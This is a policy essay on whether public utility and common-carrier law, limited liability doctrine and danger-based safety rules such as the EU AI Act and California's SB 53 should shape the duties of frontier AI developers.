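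*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) went further. In 1932 New York's dairy farmers were getting much less for their milk than it cost to produce. A legislative committee heard 254 witnesses and concluded that price-cutting was ruining farmers, who might then take less care to keep milk free of contamination. The state set up a board, which fixed the retail price at nine cents a quart. Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, the fixed price of the milk alone, and the state convicted him.

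In *Nebbia v. New York*, Nebbia argued that a state could control prices only in businesses "affected with a public interest", by which he meant utilities, monopolies and firms that relied on a public franchise. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the Court, agreed that the milk trade was none of these things. But he noted that Munn & Scott "held no franchise from the state" either, and that the Court had since upheld price controls in markets with plenty of competition. He concluded that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses that a state could regulate in this way, and that "affected with a public interest" meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry for the public good.

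Since *Nebbia*, American legislatures have been able to control a firm's prices without showing that the firm occupies a special position. The public utility tradition is therefore of little use now for deciding whether a legislature has the legal authority to impose a duty, but it still helps in judging whether the duty is fair or wise. By that test, the price controls in *Munn* are easier to justify than those in *Nebbia*. In *Munn*, Illinois protected farmers from nine firms that had agreed not to compete. In *Nebbia*, New York stopped a grocer from selling cheap milk during the Depression, when competition between grocers was the only thing helping his customers.

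The tradition bases special duties on both market power and public dependence. People need bread, but a town with ten bakers has little reason to regulate them. The only maker of a coveted watch can charge what it likes, but nobody suffers much by going without one. A water company's customers need water and can't buy it elsewhere, so the case for special duties is strongest there.

### The regulatory compact

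Field could have accepted the usual explanation of American electricity regulation. Under what lawyers call the regulatory compact, a state gives a utility a monopoly over a territory. In exchange, the utility must serve everyone there and let the state control its prices and investments, as Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes.

The compact and *Munn* support much the same duties until the privilege ends. Suppose a city repeals its water company's exclusive franchise, but no rival lays pipes. Under the compact, the company could ask to be released from its duties because it has lost the franchise it received in exchange. Under *Munn*, its duties continue because households still have only one supplier. *Munn* handles this case better, but the compact better explains why the state owes a utility a fair chance to recover money it spent because it was legally required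 to serve everyone.

States granted these territories because they thought that electricity and water networks were natural monopolies. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could. Economists define this through the cost function. Let *C(q)* be the lowest cost of producing an amount *q*. Cost is **subadditive** at *q* if

*C(q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)*

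for every way of dividing *q* among two or more firms.

Suppose a water network costs $10 million a year to own and maintain, plus $100 for each household it serves. One company can serve a town of 50,000 households for $15 million, or $300 per household. If two companies split the town, each would need its own network, which would waste $10 million a year and raise the total cost to $25 million, or $500 per household. But a company without a rival could charge each household $800, because people will pay a lot for water.

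Subadditivity depends on the size of the market. If a network can serve at most 50,000 households, a city of 100,000 needs two networks, so two companies can supply it as cheaply as one.

### How regulators set prices

A regulator first works out how much money the utility should collect from all its customers in a year. This sum is the revenue requirement:

*R = O + rB*

Here *O* is operating costs, including depreciation and taxes. *B* is the rate base, which is the money invested in pipes and other assets that the utility has not yet recovered through depreciation. The regulator chooses *r*, the allowed return on that money. If the water company has a rate base of $100 million, an allowed return of 7 percent and operating costs of $8 million, its revenue requirement is $8 million plus $7 million. That total of $15 million comes to $300 for each of 50,000 households.

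The formula lets the company cover its costs and pay its investors without charging $800. It also rewards the company for spending on capital. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated firm will use too much capital if its allowed return is higher than the return its investors require. If the water company's investors require only 5 percent, each extra $10 million in the rate base gives them $200,000 a year more than they require.

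Suppose the town's pipes leak. The company could replace them for $10 million, or spend $300,000 a year on sensors and repairs that work just as well. The new pipes would cost customers $700,000 in the first year, before depreciation. The company recovers what it spends on sensors but earns no profit on them, so it prefers the pipes. Knowledge Problem describes the same bias in electricity, where digital technology could get more out of existing wires for less than new ones would cost. A regulator can refuse to let customers pay for a wasteful investment, but only if it knows enough about the business to recognise one.

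In return for its protected revenue, a utility must connect anyone in its territory who will pay the regulated price and meet reasonable terms. It can't abandon a street even if serving it is unprofitable. It must also treat similar customers alike. The Illinois law of 1871 required each grain elevator to publish its rates and apply them to everyone's grain. A utility may charge different prices when customers cost different amounts to serve, so a factory may pay less per unit of electricity than a house.

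The terms can be demanding. After forecasting a surge in demand from data centres, the electricity company AEP Ohio paused new connections for them. It later required the largest data centres to sign 12-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserved for them, so that households would not have to pay for unused power stations.

### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor, argued in *The New Utilities* (2018) that the public utility tradition should apply to modern infrastructure in private hands, including online platforms. His criteria are whether a service is cheapest to produce at a large scale, whether many other activities depend on it, and whether its users are vulnerable because they can't easily leave. His remedies go beyond price control to include public options (basic versions of a service that government provides alongside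 private ones) and rules that keep an essential service separate from its owner's other businesses.

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Tejas Narechania concluded that some AI applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where they are very expensive to develop and network effects are strong. Network effects can arise in AI when more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. He thinks regulators could limit intrusive data collection and biased results in such monopolies by applying the powers they once used on railways and telephone companies.

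Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman later wrote *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which divides the industry into layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models, and applications. A firm that dominates one layer can favour its own business in the next. For example, a cloud company that also develops models might give a rival developer slower service or a worse price. Narechania and Sitaraman would use older tools against this, such as requiring firms to treat customers equally or forbidding one company to own businesses in two layers.

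Others make the comparison more loosely. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* says that the large general models share features with electric infrastructure, and points to safety risks such as help with biological weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes a future in which intelligence is metered like electricity, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026). But metering is only a way of charging, and doesn't make a service a public utility.

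The argument from natural monopoly is more serious, and a simple version of it works. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop a model and another $1 billion in computing to answer everyone's questions for a year. One developer could do this for $2 billion, while two developers that each built a model and served half the market would spend $3 billion in total. Costs are therefore subadditive, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market for less than several could, as is also true of water.

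But films also cost far more to make than to show to another audience, and no one concludes that a country should have only one. Unlike a second water network, which delivers the same water, a second model gives different and possibly better answers, and it puts pressure on the first developer to improve. The test for subadditivity compares the costs of producing a fixed output, so it leaves out the main benefit of having rivals when the product is changing quickly.

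The investments also differ in how long they last. Water pipes can last fifty years or more, so a newcomer has to compete with a company that paid for its network long ago. A leading model loses much of its commercial value within a year or two. Its developer then has to pay for another one, and a newcomer with enough money can enter the market at that point. Much of the incumbent's advantage is in its experienced staff, its data and its customers.

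### How concentrated is model development?

The best evidence for the utility comparison is how much money a developer needs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise almost fourteenfold in three years. Public Utilities Fortnightly reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said reasoning models need roughly 100 times the computation of the previous generation. Huang sells the chips, so his figure deserves some caution, but few companies could afford even a much smaller increase.

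Falling prices are evidence against market power. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that, as newer models came out, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. A secure monopolist would have passed on less of that saving to customers. Some of the fall may be temporary, because investors are covering losses while developers compete for customers. The figures also track the price of performance that earlier models had already reached, so a customer who needs the very best model may not see any fall in price.

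The leading model also changes often. OpenAI was clearly ahead for about a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each held first place on widely used rankings. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

That lag limits what a leading developer can charge. If a law firm can wait three months for a nearly equivalent model that dozens of companies are free to host, it won't pay an enormous premium to avoid the wait. The limit is weaker for a firm that has spent a year fitting its software around one model and would have to test everything again. The limit also depends on companies continuing to publish weights, which they can stop doing at any time. And a model that does well on standard tests may still be worse at unusual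 or long tasks.

Nine firms ran Chicago's grain elevators and still had market power, so the presence of several AI developers doesn't rule it out. But the elevator firms agreed on their prices, whereas AI developers have been undercutting one another. Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility*, a sponsored article by an investor at National Grid Partners, which belongs to a British energy utility, argues for public involvement. Even so, it accepts that AI has more room for small competitors than electricity did, and warns that a monopoly model could hold back start-ups.

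The suppliers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment look more like the elevators. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips used for AI, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Building rival capacity takes years. If market power justifies special duties, the case for requiring Nvidia to treat its customers equally is stronger than the case for setting the price of a chatbot. For model developers, the evidence currently favours competition law, which can block mergers and punish price-fixing without setting prices.

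### The common-carrier argument

A common carrier must accept anyone who will pay, whether or not its prices are regulated, so someone who thinks AI prices are low enough might still want developers to accept every customer.

The argument became prominent because of social media. While president, Donald Trump blocked some of his critics on Twitter, and they sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in April 2021, after Trump had left office and Twitter had removed his account. Justice Clarence Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ.*, agreed, but pointed out that Twitter's power to remove a president from its platform was greater than Trump's power to block a few people from his own page. He suggested that if private control over online speech was the problem, part of the solution might lie in old laws that limited a company's right to turn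 people away.

Thomas reviewed several justifications for those laws. Some scholars would apply them only to companies with substantial market power, while others think it is enough that a company holds itself out as open to all. Thomas thought it not very helpful to ask whether a business is "of public interest", because most things are. Field had made the same objection to Waite. Thomas also noted that governments had sometimes given carriers special favours in return, such as immunity from certain lawsuits, so his case for regulation draws on government privileges as well as a company's position in the market.

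Justice Thomas concluded only that the similarities "may give legislators strong arguments" for regulating some platforms like carriers, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Can Congress stop Twitter from blocking users?*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* also reads him as saying that legislatures could impose such duties, not that platforms generally have them already.

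Florida and Texas passed laws along these lines within months. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's main feed or YouTube's homepage. She reasoned that a company is speaking when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of opinion.

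Market power did not change this. Kagan recalled an earlier case in which California ordered Pacific Gas & Electric to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The company was a private utility with special duties, including supplying gas to everyone, but the Court still held that the state could not make it carry views it disagreed with.

*Moody* left some room for common-carrier rules. Kagan contrasted the platforms with a shopping mall that had to let people hand out leaflets, and with law schools that had to let military recruiters interview on campus. Neither was expressing anything by choosing whom to admit. A company can be speaking in one part of its business and not in another. Kagan expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own. Thomas, who agreed only with the result, wrote that the lower courts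 should continue to consider the common-carrier doctrine.

The decision suggests where a duty to serve would be easiest to defend, although it wasn't about AI models. A company that rents out computing power resembles the mall because it doesn't choose what its customers compute. A developer that trains its chatbot to decline some requests and answer others in a particular tone looks more like an editor, though a court might find that nobody at the company chose any given answer. A law that barred a developer from closing accounts over the holder's political party would be easier to defend than one that dictated its model's answers about politics.

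### Which utility duties would make AI safer?

Utility law developed to stop firms from overcharging and excluding people. Safety advocates worry instead that a model will escape its developer's control or help someone do serious harm. Some of the usual utility duties help with these risks more than others.

| Utility duty | Possible benefit for safety | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Price limits | None directly | They make harmful uses cheaper along with useful ones |
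| Recovery of approved costs | Less reason to skimp on testing | The company profits from building more computing capacity |
| Approval before new construction | A regulator could stop a dangerous project | Utility regulators mainly ask whether customers need it |
| Duty to serve | None directly | It may discourage a developer from refusing dangerous requests |
| Reporting and inspection | Outsiders can discover problems | It should cover small developers of dangerous models too |

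A developer in a close race may cut a month of testing because a rival won't wait. That pressure would largely disappear if the developer had a protected territory and could recover the cost of approved safety work from its customers. But the state would have to replace competition with a monopoly, and customers would lose falling prices and a choice of models. The Averch–Johnson effect would also give the protected firm a reason to build larger data centres than it needed, and more computing power makes more capable models possible. A rule requiring every developer to complete the same tests before release would remove most of the pressure without a monopoly.

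The disclosure and inspection rules in the Illinois laws are a better precedent than the price cap. Elevators mixed the grain of different owners and gave each owner a receipt. According to the magazine American Heritage, people treated these receipts much like bank bills and presumed that warehousemen were honest, a presumption that proved "quite unjustified". The 1870 constitution required warehouses in large cities to state under oath each week the amount and grade of grain they held. Owners could examine their grain and the warehouse's books. An AI developer's customers also rely on claims that they can't check themselves, such as the claim that a model will not assist in an attack.

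But these duties do not depend on market power. A warehouse with a hundred competitors can issue a false receipt, and a developer with 1 percent of the market can release a model that helps someone make a weapon. If the reason for inspections is danger, they should apply to every developer whose model is dangerous enough, which makes them general regulation. A rule limited to dominant firms would miss some of the risk and might burden a dominant firm whose models were harmless.

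The duty to serve on reasonable terms has always allowed reasonable refusals, provided that the business applied the same rule to everyone. A railway had to carry a farmer's wheat, but it could refuse a badly packed crate of explosives, and an innkeeper could turn away a guest who was starting fights. A similar duty for AI developers may therefore conflict less with safety than it seems to, because they could still refuse dangerous customers.

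AI makes those refusals harder to judge. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about a virus, and a developer usually can't tell from the question alone which of them is asking. A developer with no duty to serve can refuse both, but one with that duty may have to justify refusing the researcher. If lawsuits over wrongful refusals are expensive, it will answer more of the doubtful requests. The developer also has a stronger claim than a telegraph company to decide what its product will help with, because an AI model writes the answer, while a telegraph company could carry a message without understanding it.

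Unlimited discretion has drawbacks too. A developer that sells access to its model might also run a drug-discovery business. If it cuts off a competing drug company and cites the risk of biological weapons, the competitor can't easily tell whether that is the real reason. A rule against discrimination could require the developer to publish its criteria, apply them to its own drug business, and allow a quick appeal to someone independent. The developer could still refuse anyone who failed the criteria and ask for proof that a customer runs a real laboratory.

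Dependence also supports a duty to give reasonable notice before withdrawing a model, even where there are several competitors. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a particular model may need months to test a replacement. If the developer withdraws the model overnight, patients may suffer even though other models are on sale. Requiring notice would protect them with little burden on the developer. There should be an exception for a model that turns out to be too dangerous to leave running.

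## Where the argument from privilege fails for ordinary commercial firms

A neighbourhood restaurant couldn't operate without the state, even though it has no monopoly or government loan. Trucks bring its vegetables over public roads, the police come when someone smashes a window, and a court will enforce its lease. Its owner has probably registered it as a company, so that she can keep her house if the business fails. Some people conclude that even a firm like this owes the public special duties in return. In *Are Corporations Creatures of the State?*, Robert Hessen of Stanford's Hoover Institution writes that the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader believed every corporation receives special privileges through its charter. Critics like Nader want corporations to accept special restrictions in exchange.

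### What the restaurant shares with everyone else

A special duty is one that the restaurant owes and other people don't, so the reason for it must be something that sets the restaurant apart. Using public roads doesn't set it apart, because other restaurants and private drivers use them too. If using the roads obliged the restaurant to give a tenth of its meals to a food bank, it would also oblige a pensioner who drives to the supermarket to give away a tenth of her dinners. General benefits can support general duties, such as paying taxes and obeying the law, but the restaurant already has those duties.

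Some firms use more of a general benefit than others. Suppose each of a delivery company's 1,000 vans does $500 of damage to the roads a year, and the company pays $400 a year in fuel tax per van. The company then costs other taxpayers $100,000 a year. That is a good reason to raise the fuel tax or charge a toll on vans, which the restaurant would also pay if it had a van, but a poor reason to tell the company whom to put on its board.

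Business owners usually reply that their taxes have already paid for public services. This is roughly right, though no firm's tax bill matches what it receives. The restaurant might pay $60,000 a year in tax, and lose $200,000 a year without police or courts. Nearly everyone gains more from police and courts than they pay for them, which is why it makes sense to have them. If the restaurant owed the other $140,000, almost everyone would owe everyone else for the same reason, and the debts would largely cancel out. A software shop that makes no profit may pay no corporate income tax. A legislature that dislikes this can change the tax, and the change should cover every unprofitable company.

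The owner also did nothing to get most of this help. On the fair-play view, people owe a debt only for benefits they accept, and she sought police patrols no more than her neighbours did.

Finally, the inference puts no limit on what the state may demand. The state's help to a restaurant has no particular connection to food banks, wages or opening hours, so it supports a demand about any of them equally well. It would also support requiring the owner to display the mayor's portrait, and since the state helps every household too, it would support requiring the same of them. A defender can answer that only reasonable demands count, but must then say what makes a demand reasonable, for example that it prevents food poisoning. That reason would support the demand just as well if the state had never helped the restaurant.

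### When a company can't pay its victims

The corporate form is harder to dismiss because it brings limited liability, which means shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts themselves. Suppose the restaurant has $200,000 in assets and no insurance, and its delivery driver hits a cyclist, whose injuries cost her $1 million. If two partners owned the restaurant without incorporating, she could go after their savings and houses for the rest. Because it is a company, she normally can't recover the other $800,000.

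Hessen gave the best-known argument that limited liability is not a privilege. In *A New Concept of Corporations* (1979), he argued that people create the features of a corporation by contract, which would leave the concession theory with nothing to explain. His test for a special privilege was whether corporations have a feature that partnerships lack and can't obtain by agreement, and he applied it to three features.

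One supposed privilege is that a company can sue and own property in its own name. Hessen replied that partners can get much the same result by appointing trustees, and that being easy to sue is hardly a benefit. Another is that a company continues when its owners die, but partners can also agree to continue the business, and many law firms have lasted a century or more.

The remaining supposed privilege is limited liability, which Hessen thought was an implied contract for ordinary debts. In *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, Hessen explains that lenders can tell from the "Inc." after a firm's name that they can claim only the company's assets. A bank that dislikes this can refuse to lend unless the owner personally guarantees the loan, as banks often do with new businesses. So the restaurant's owner may well lose her house to the bank despite limited liability.

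This explains the bank's position well, but the cyclist never saw the letters "Inc." and never agreed to anything. Hessen admitted that no contract could explain her loss, but he asked why anyone except the driver should have to pay her. The old rule that a master pays for his servant's wrongs assumes that the master chose and supervised the servant. An investor with a few shares in an airline does neither. Hessen therefore wanted liability to fall on whoever controls the business, which in a company means its officers.

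His answer protects the passive investor but not the restaurant's owner, who hires the drivers herself. Hessen agreed, and called it an injustice that a sole proprietor can form a company, leave it short of money and insurance, and let accident victims bear the cost. He also considered defining a privilege as an immunity that the law gives one party at another's expense. By that definition, current law gives the owner a privilege at the cyclist's expense.

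Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), explain why this matters for safety as well as fairness. Accident victims can't check a company's finances before it injures them, or charge it more for the risk, so the owners alone can decide how much of their property to expose to claims. A company with little to lose will then spend too little on precautions.

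Schley objects that limited liability is a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) cites an estimate that the risks limited liability shifts to others cost the economy 20 percent of GDP. That figure is hard to believe, but the absence of well-known victims isn't strong evidence for Schley's view, since people rarely sue a company that has nothing. Hansmann and Kraakman also report that tobacco and waste companies had openly put risky work into separate subsidiaries to protect their other assets.

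Limited liability is worth much more to some firms than to others. If the restaurant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that leaves $800,000 unpaid, the protection is worth about $800 a year to its owner. For a shop that writes invoicing software, it is worth almost nothing. For a chemical hauler with $2 million in assets and the same yearly chance of a spill that does $500 million of harm, it is worth $498,000 a year. Limited liability is a general benefit in form, since anyone can incorporate, but most of its value goes to firms that could do far more harm than they could pay for.

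The cyclist's complaint is a reason to make sure that a firm can pay for the accidents it causes. The state could require the haulier to hold more capital or to insure against a spill, and an insurer would then have good reason to check the haulier's brakes. Neither rule would give the state any say over the haulier's wages, donations or choice of customers. The complaint doesn't justify such a say, because limited liability doesn't shift the losses from those decisions onto accident victims.

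Hansmann and Kraakman prefer a more radical remedy, which is to make each shareholder liable for a share of the unpaid damages. Someone with a hundred-thousandth of the stock would pay $500 towards a shortfall of $50 million. California had such a rule from 1849 to 1931, apparently without crippling its industry. Hansmann and Kraakman regard compulsory insurance mainly as a supplement, because officials can't set the right amount for every kind of business. New York taxi companies, for example, bought the minimum cover the law required, which was usually a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident.

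The American hazardous waste industry provides some evidence for combining the two approaches. In the 1970s it consisted of many small companies with few assets. In 1976 Congress required them to hold minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 statute let courts extend liability to some parent companies, customers and lenders. The industry then consolidated into fewer, larger firms with more capital. It is hard to say how much the insurance requirement achieved by itself, because several rules changed within a few years, including rules that forced firms to buy expensive equipment.

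LoPucki would instead make the people who control a company liable for the harm it does. This is close to Hessen's principle, although Hessen was defending corporations and LoPucki is attacking their main legal protection. Verstein would have the state of incorporation, which granted the limited liability, pay what the company can't. He argues that American states compete for incorporation fees by offering generous limited liability, while victims elsewhere bear much of the cost. *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) explains that a state could respond by making shareholders cover its bill. All these remedies are meant to compensate victims, and none requires a general power over how companies run their business.

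### If the law makes all property

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), by Robert Hale, who taught at Columbia University, points out that a government protecting property does more than prevent violence. The government also forbids everyone but the owner to use a thing, however peacefully. A man with no money may not eat any particular loaf or farm any particular field unless its owner lets him, so he works for wages to get that permission. Hale was attacking claims like the one the restaurant's owner might make, that apart from incorporation she has built her business without help and should be left alone.

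Hale called this coercion, and he said the same of the five cents a customer pays for a bag of peanuts and the higher wage a worker wins by threatening to quit. He used the word neutrally, writing that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". On his account, the restaurant depends on the state for every dollar it takes in, because the law stops people from eating its food without paying.

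Hale compared taxation to a streetcar conductor making change. A conductor who hands one passenger $4.95 and another five cents is treating them fairly if the first gave him a five-dollar bill and the second a dime. Likewise, taxing $9.99 million of a $10 million income, and none of a $10,000 income, looks monstrous if we forget that the law helped create both incomes. Hale thought the tax might be no more than "change" for the property rights that the government had given. He was discussing income that does nothing to encourage production, and he allowed that something else might justify the gap between the two incomes.

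The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel make a related argument in *The Myth of Ownership*. As *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book, explains, without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and under anarchy nobody would have an income. So nobody has a right to their pretax income, only to what a fair system would leave them after tax. If a software shop makes $300,000 and pays $63,000 in tax, its owner can't show the tax is unjust just by saying the whole $300,000 was hers.

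These arguments are effective against someone who thinks private property rules out regulation from the start. A restaurant owner can't defeat a minimum wage law just by pointing out that she never took a subsidy. She can still argue that the law is unwise or costs too much, but she has to argue about its effects.

These arguments don't justify giving a restaurant owner a duty that the restaurant across the street doesn't have. If the law created her property, it also created her rival's property, her waiters' savings and a pensioner's car. A special duty requires a difference between these owners, and Hale's reasoning applies to all of them equally. His tax example distinguishes people only by how much they have. It would apply in the same way to a fortune from restaurants, software or inherited land, so it doesn't establish what a software company in particular owes.

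Some of the confusion comes from using one baseline for two questions. It makes sense to judge a tax system's fairness by comparing it with other systems a country could have, but to judge whether one firm owes more than another, we need to compare it with other firms under the same laws. By that comparison, the airline Flair has received a cheap loan and the restaurant has received nothing.

Progressive lawyers and some conservatives now both use Hale to criticise capitalism, according to the blog post *Are Markets Coercive?*. Hale's broad use of "coercion" makes that difficult. In his sense, a waiter who threatens to quit is coercing his employer, so calling a transaction coercive doesn't tell us whether anything is wrong with it.

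### A test for special duties

The restaurant and the haulier suggest four questions to ask before deciding that a firm owes a special duty in return for a benefit:

- Is the benefit **selective**, so that comparable firms go without it?
- Did the firm **seek** it, by applying or lobbying for it?
- Is it **substantial**, after subtracting what the firm spent to earn it?
- Is the duty **connected** to the benefit, because it protects the benefit's purpose or repairs harm that the benefit causes?

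A firm has no special obligation in return for a benefit that every firm receives. If the benefit is selective but the firm never sought it, or gained almost nothing from it, the firm has at most a weak obligation. A firm that lobbied for and received a large selective benefit does owe something in return, but the state must still show a connection between that benefit and what it asks of the firm, such as a limit on pay.

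Here is how the test applies to four firms:

| Firm and benefit | Selective? | Sought? | Substantial? | A duty it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant using roads, police and courts | No | No | Yes | None beyond what everyone owes |
| Software shop with a $40,000 library contract | Yes | Yes | Barely | Protecting the library's records |
| Chemical haulier with limited liability | Only in effect | Yes | Yes | Enough insurance or capital to pay for a spill |
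| Flair, with its C$76 million government loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limiting dividends until it repays |

The software shop is the case most likely to mislead, because it has taken public money. Suppose it has sales of $2 million a year, of which $40,000 comes from running a public library's booking system. At a profit margin of 10 percent, it gains $4,000 from the contract, and the rest covers the cost of supplying the software. The town can reasonably insist that the shop keep borrowers' records safe. But if the town also required the shop to adopt the municipal pay scale for all its staff, at a cost of $100,000 a year, the shop would have to spend 25 times what it gains from the contract, and would probably give the contract up.

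A connected duty may still reach beyond the contract. If the shop keeps every customer's data on one server, the town can require it to secure the whole server, even though other customers benefit, because the library's records can't be secured separately. This reasoning doesn't cover the pay of a programmer who never touches the library's system, since that can easily be kept separate.

Flair passes the test more easily. Its government loan saves it C$3.8 million a year if a bank would have charged five percentage points more. A limit on dividends is also related to repaying the loan, unlike a ban on criticising the transport minister.

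It can be hard to tell who benefited from a privilege. A driver who bought a New York taxi medallion for $22,000 in 1961 held a valuable privilege, but he had paid its full market price to the previous owner, who kept the gain. Hale noticed this problem, and thought that someone who has paid full price for a legal right has a better claim to sympathy when the state takes it away. The city could still require the driver to charge fair fares because taxis remain scarce, but it would be harder to justify that requirement as repayment for a gain he never made.

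The test covers only what a firm owes in return for a privilege. A state may also regulate a firm because a cap on its liability gives it less reason to be careful, but the most common reason for regulating a firm doesn't depend on any benefit the firm receives from the state.

### Duties based on danger

A restaurant owes nothing special for using the roads, but a health inspector can close its kitchen because unsafe food can kill people. That risk would justify the inspection even if the owner made little use of public services, and it would also justify inspecting a charity that gives meals away. A cold store and a trained chef may cost the restaurant far more than any return it could owe for public services.

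Likewise, a frontier AI developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon should test for that before release, whether or not the developer has ever had a government contract. Two laws already bind developers on this basis, and a third takes effect in January 2027. All three rely partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Which models or developers | Some of the duties | Status |
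|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Applied from August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents; the larger developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
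| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds that amendments brought close to California's | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, so the EU law covers more models. It also requires developers of less powerful general-purpose models to meet lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation.

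These thresholds apply whether or not a developer has received a subsidy, a contract or a tax break. The laws are therefore general regulation, even though only a few companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties.

A threshold that tracks danger is hard to find. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment limited this to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) points out that no research had identified 10²⁶ as the level at which models become dangerous. Supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

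Training compute has become less reliable, even as a rough guide. OpenAI's o1, released in the same month as the veto, was trained to reason through a question before answering, and it performs better when it uses more computing power to do so. That extra computing happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count it. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Regulators also have to decide whether to count the computing a developer may use to generate training data with another model, or to start a training run that it abandons halfway and restarts.

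Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Regulating the company also covers dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a new training method.

Spending serves here as evidence of danger, which distinguishes a spending threshold from the old demand that large corporations owe more because they are large. If a company spent $2 billion on AI that recommends films and could show that it was harmless, the reason for regulating it would disappear, whereas an obligation based on public support would remain. The argument from harm would also cover a start-up that built a dangerous model for $20 million, even if a spending threshold missed it.

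California's revenue threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the models are equally capable of helping an attacker. One developer has annual revenue of $600 million and the other has $50 million. Both must report critical safety incidents, but only the first must publish a safety framework. Revenue roughly indicates how many people use a model, which matters for harms that grow with the number of users. But a biological attack might need only one user, so revenue is a poor guide to that risk. The threshold is easier to defend on the grounds that paperwork costs a small company proportionately more, and a legislature may accept some risk to keep small companies in the market.

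The argument from harm also requires evidence, and that is its main disadvantage compared with a condition on a loan. A lender can ask for a dividend limit without proving that dividends are dangerous. A government that wants to stop a developer from releasing a model should have good reason to think the model could do serious damage, and experts still disagree about how likely many of the risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main aims of regulation, at least for now, should be to reduce that disagreement by giving the government and the public better information.

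This supports requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome rules. Reporting an accident costs a developer little, so a plausible risk is enough to justify requiring it. Delaying a release for six months could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and its customers would go without a useful product. A regulator should need more specific evidence to require a delay, such as test results showing that the model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon.

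## What frontier AI developers receive from governments

Safety laws like California's apply to AI developers whether or not the state has helped them. Anyone who wants to ask more of OpenAI or Anthropic in return for public support must first show that these companies receive it. Much of what people call support for AI goes to other companies. A lease of federal land goes to the company that builds the data centre, and a sales tax exemption on servers goes to the company that buys them, often a cloud company such as Amazon. Developers gain only if these companies pass on some of the savings through lower prices. Google is hard to classify because it develops models, designs chips and runs a cloud business.

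News reports also tend to mix money a government has paid with ideas someone raised in a meeting. For each benefit, we can ask whether a developer has received it, a government has offered it, someone has formally proposed it, or people have only discussed it.

### Federal contracts

In June 2025 the US Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million for prototype AI systems. A month later it made agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was to run for two years. The ceiling overstates what the developers were paid. When the department announced OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million, and it was free to order much less than the full amount.

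AI developers have offered civilian agencies their chatbots at well below the usual price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer, and Google charged 47 cents. If a year's licence normally costs $400 a person, an agency with 10,000 staff gets software with a list price of $4 million for $1. Here the company is supporting the government, though it hopes that the staff will get used to its chatbot and that the agency will pay full price later.

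### Measuring dependence

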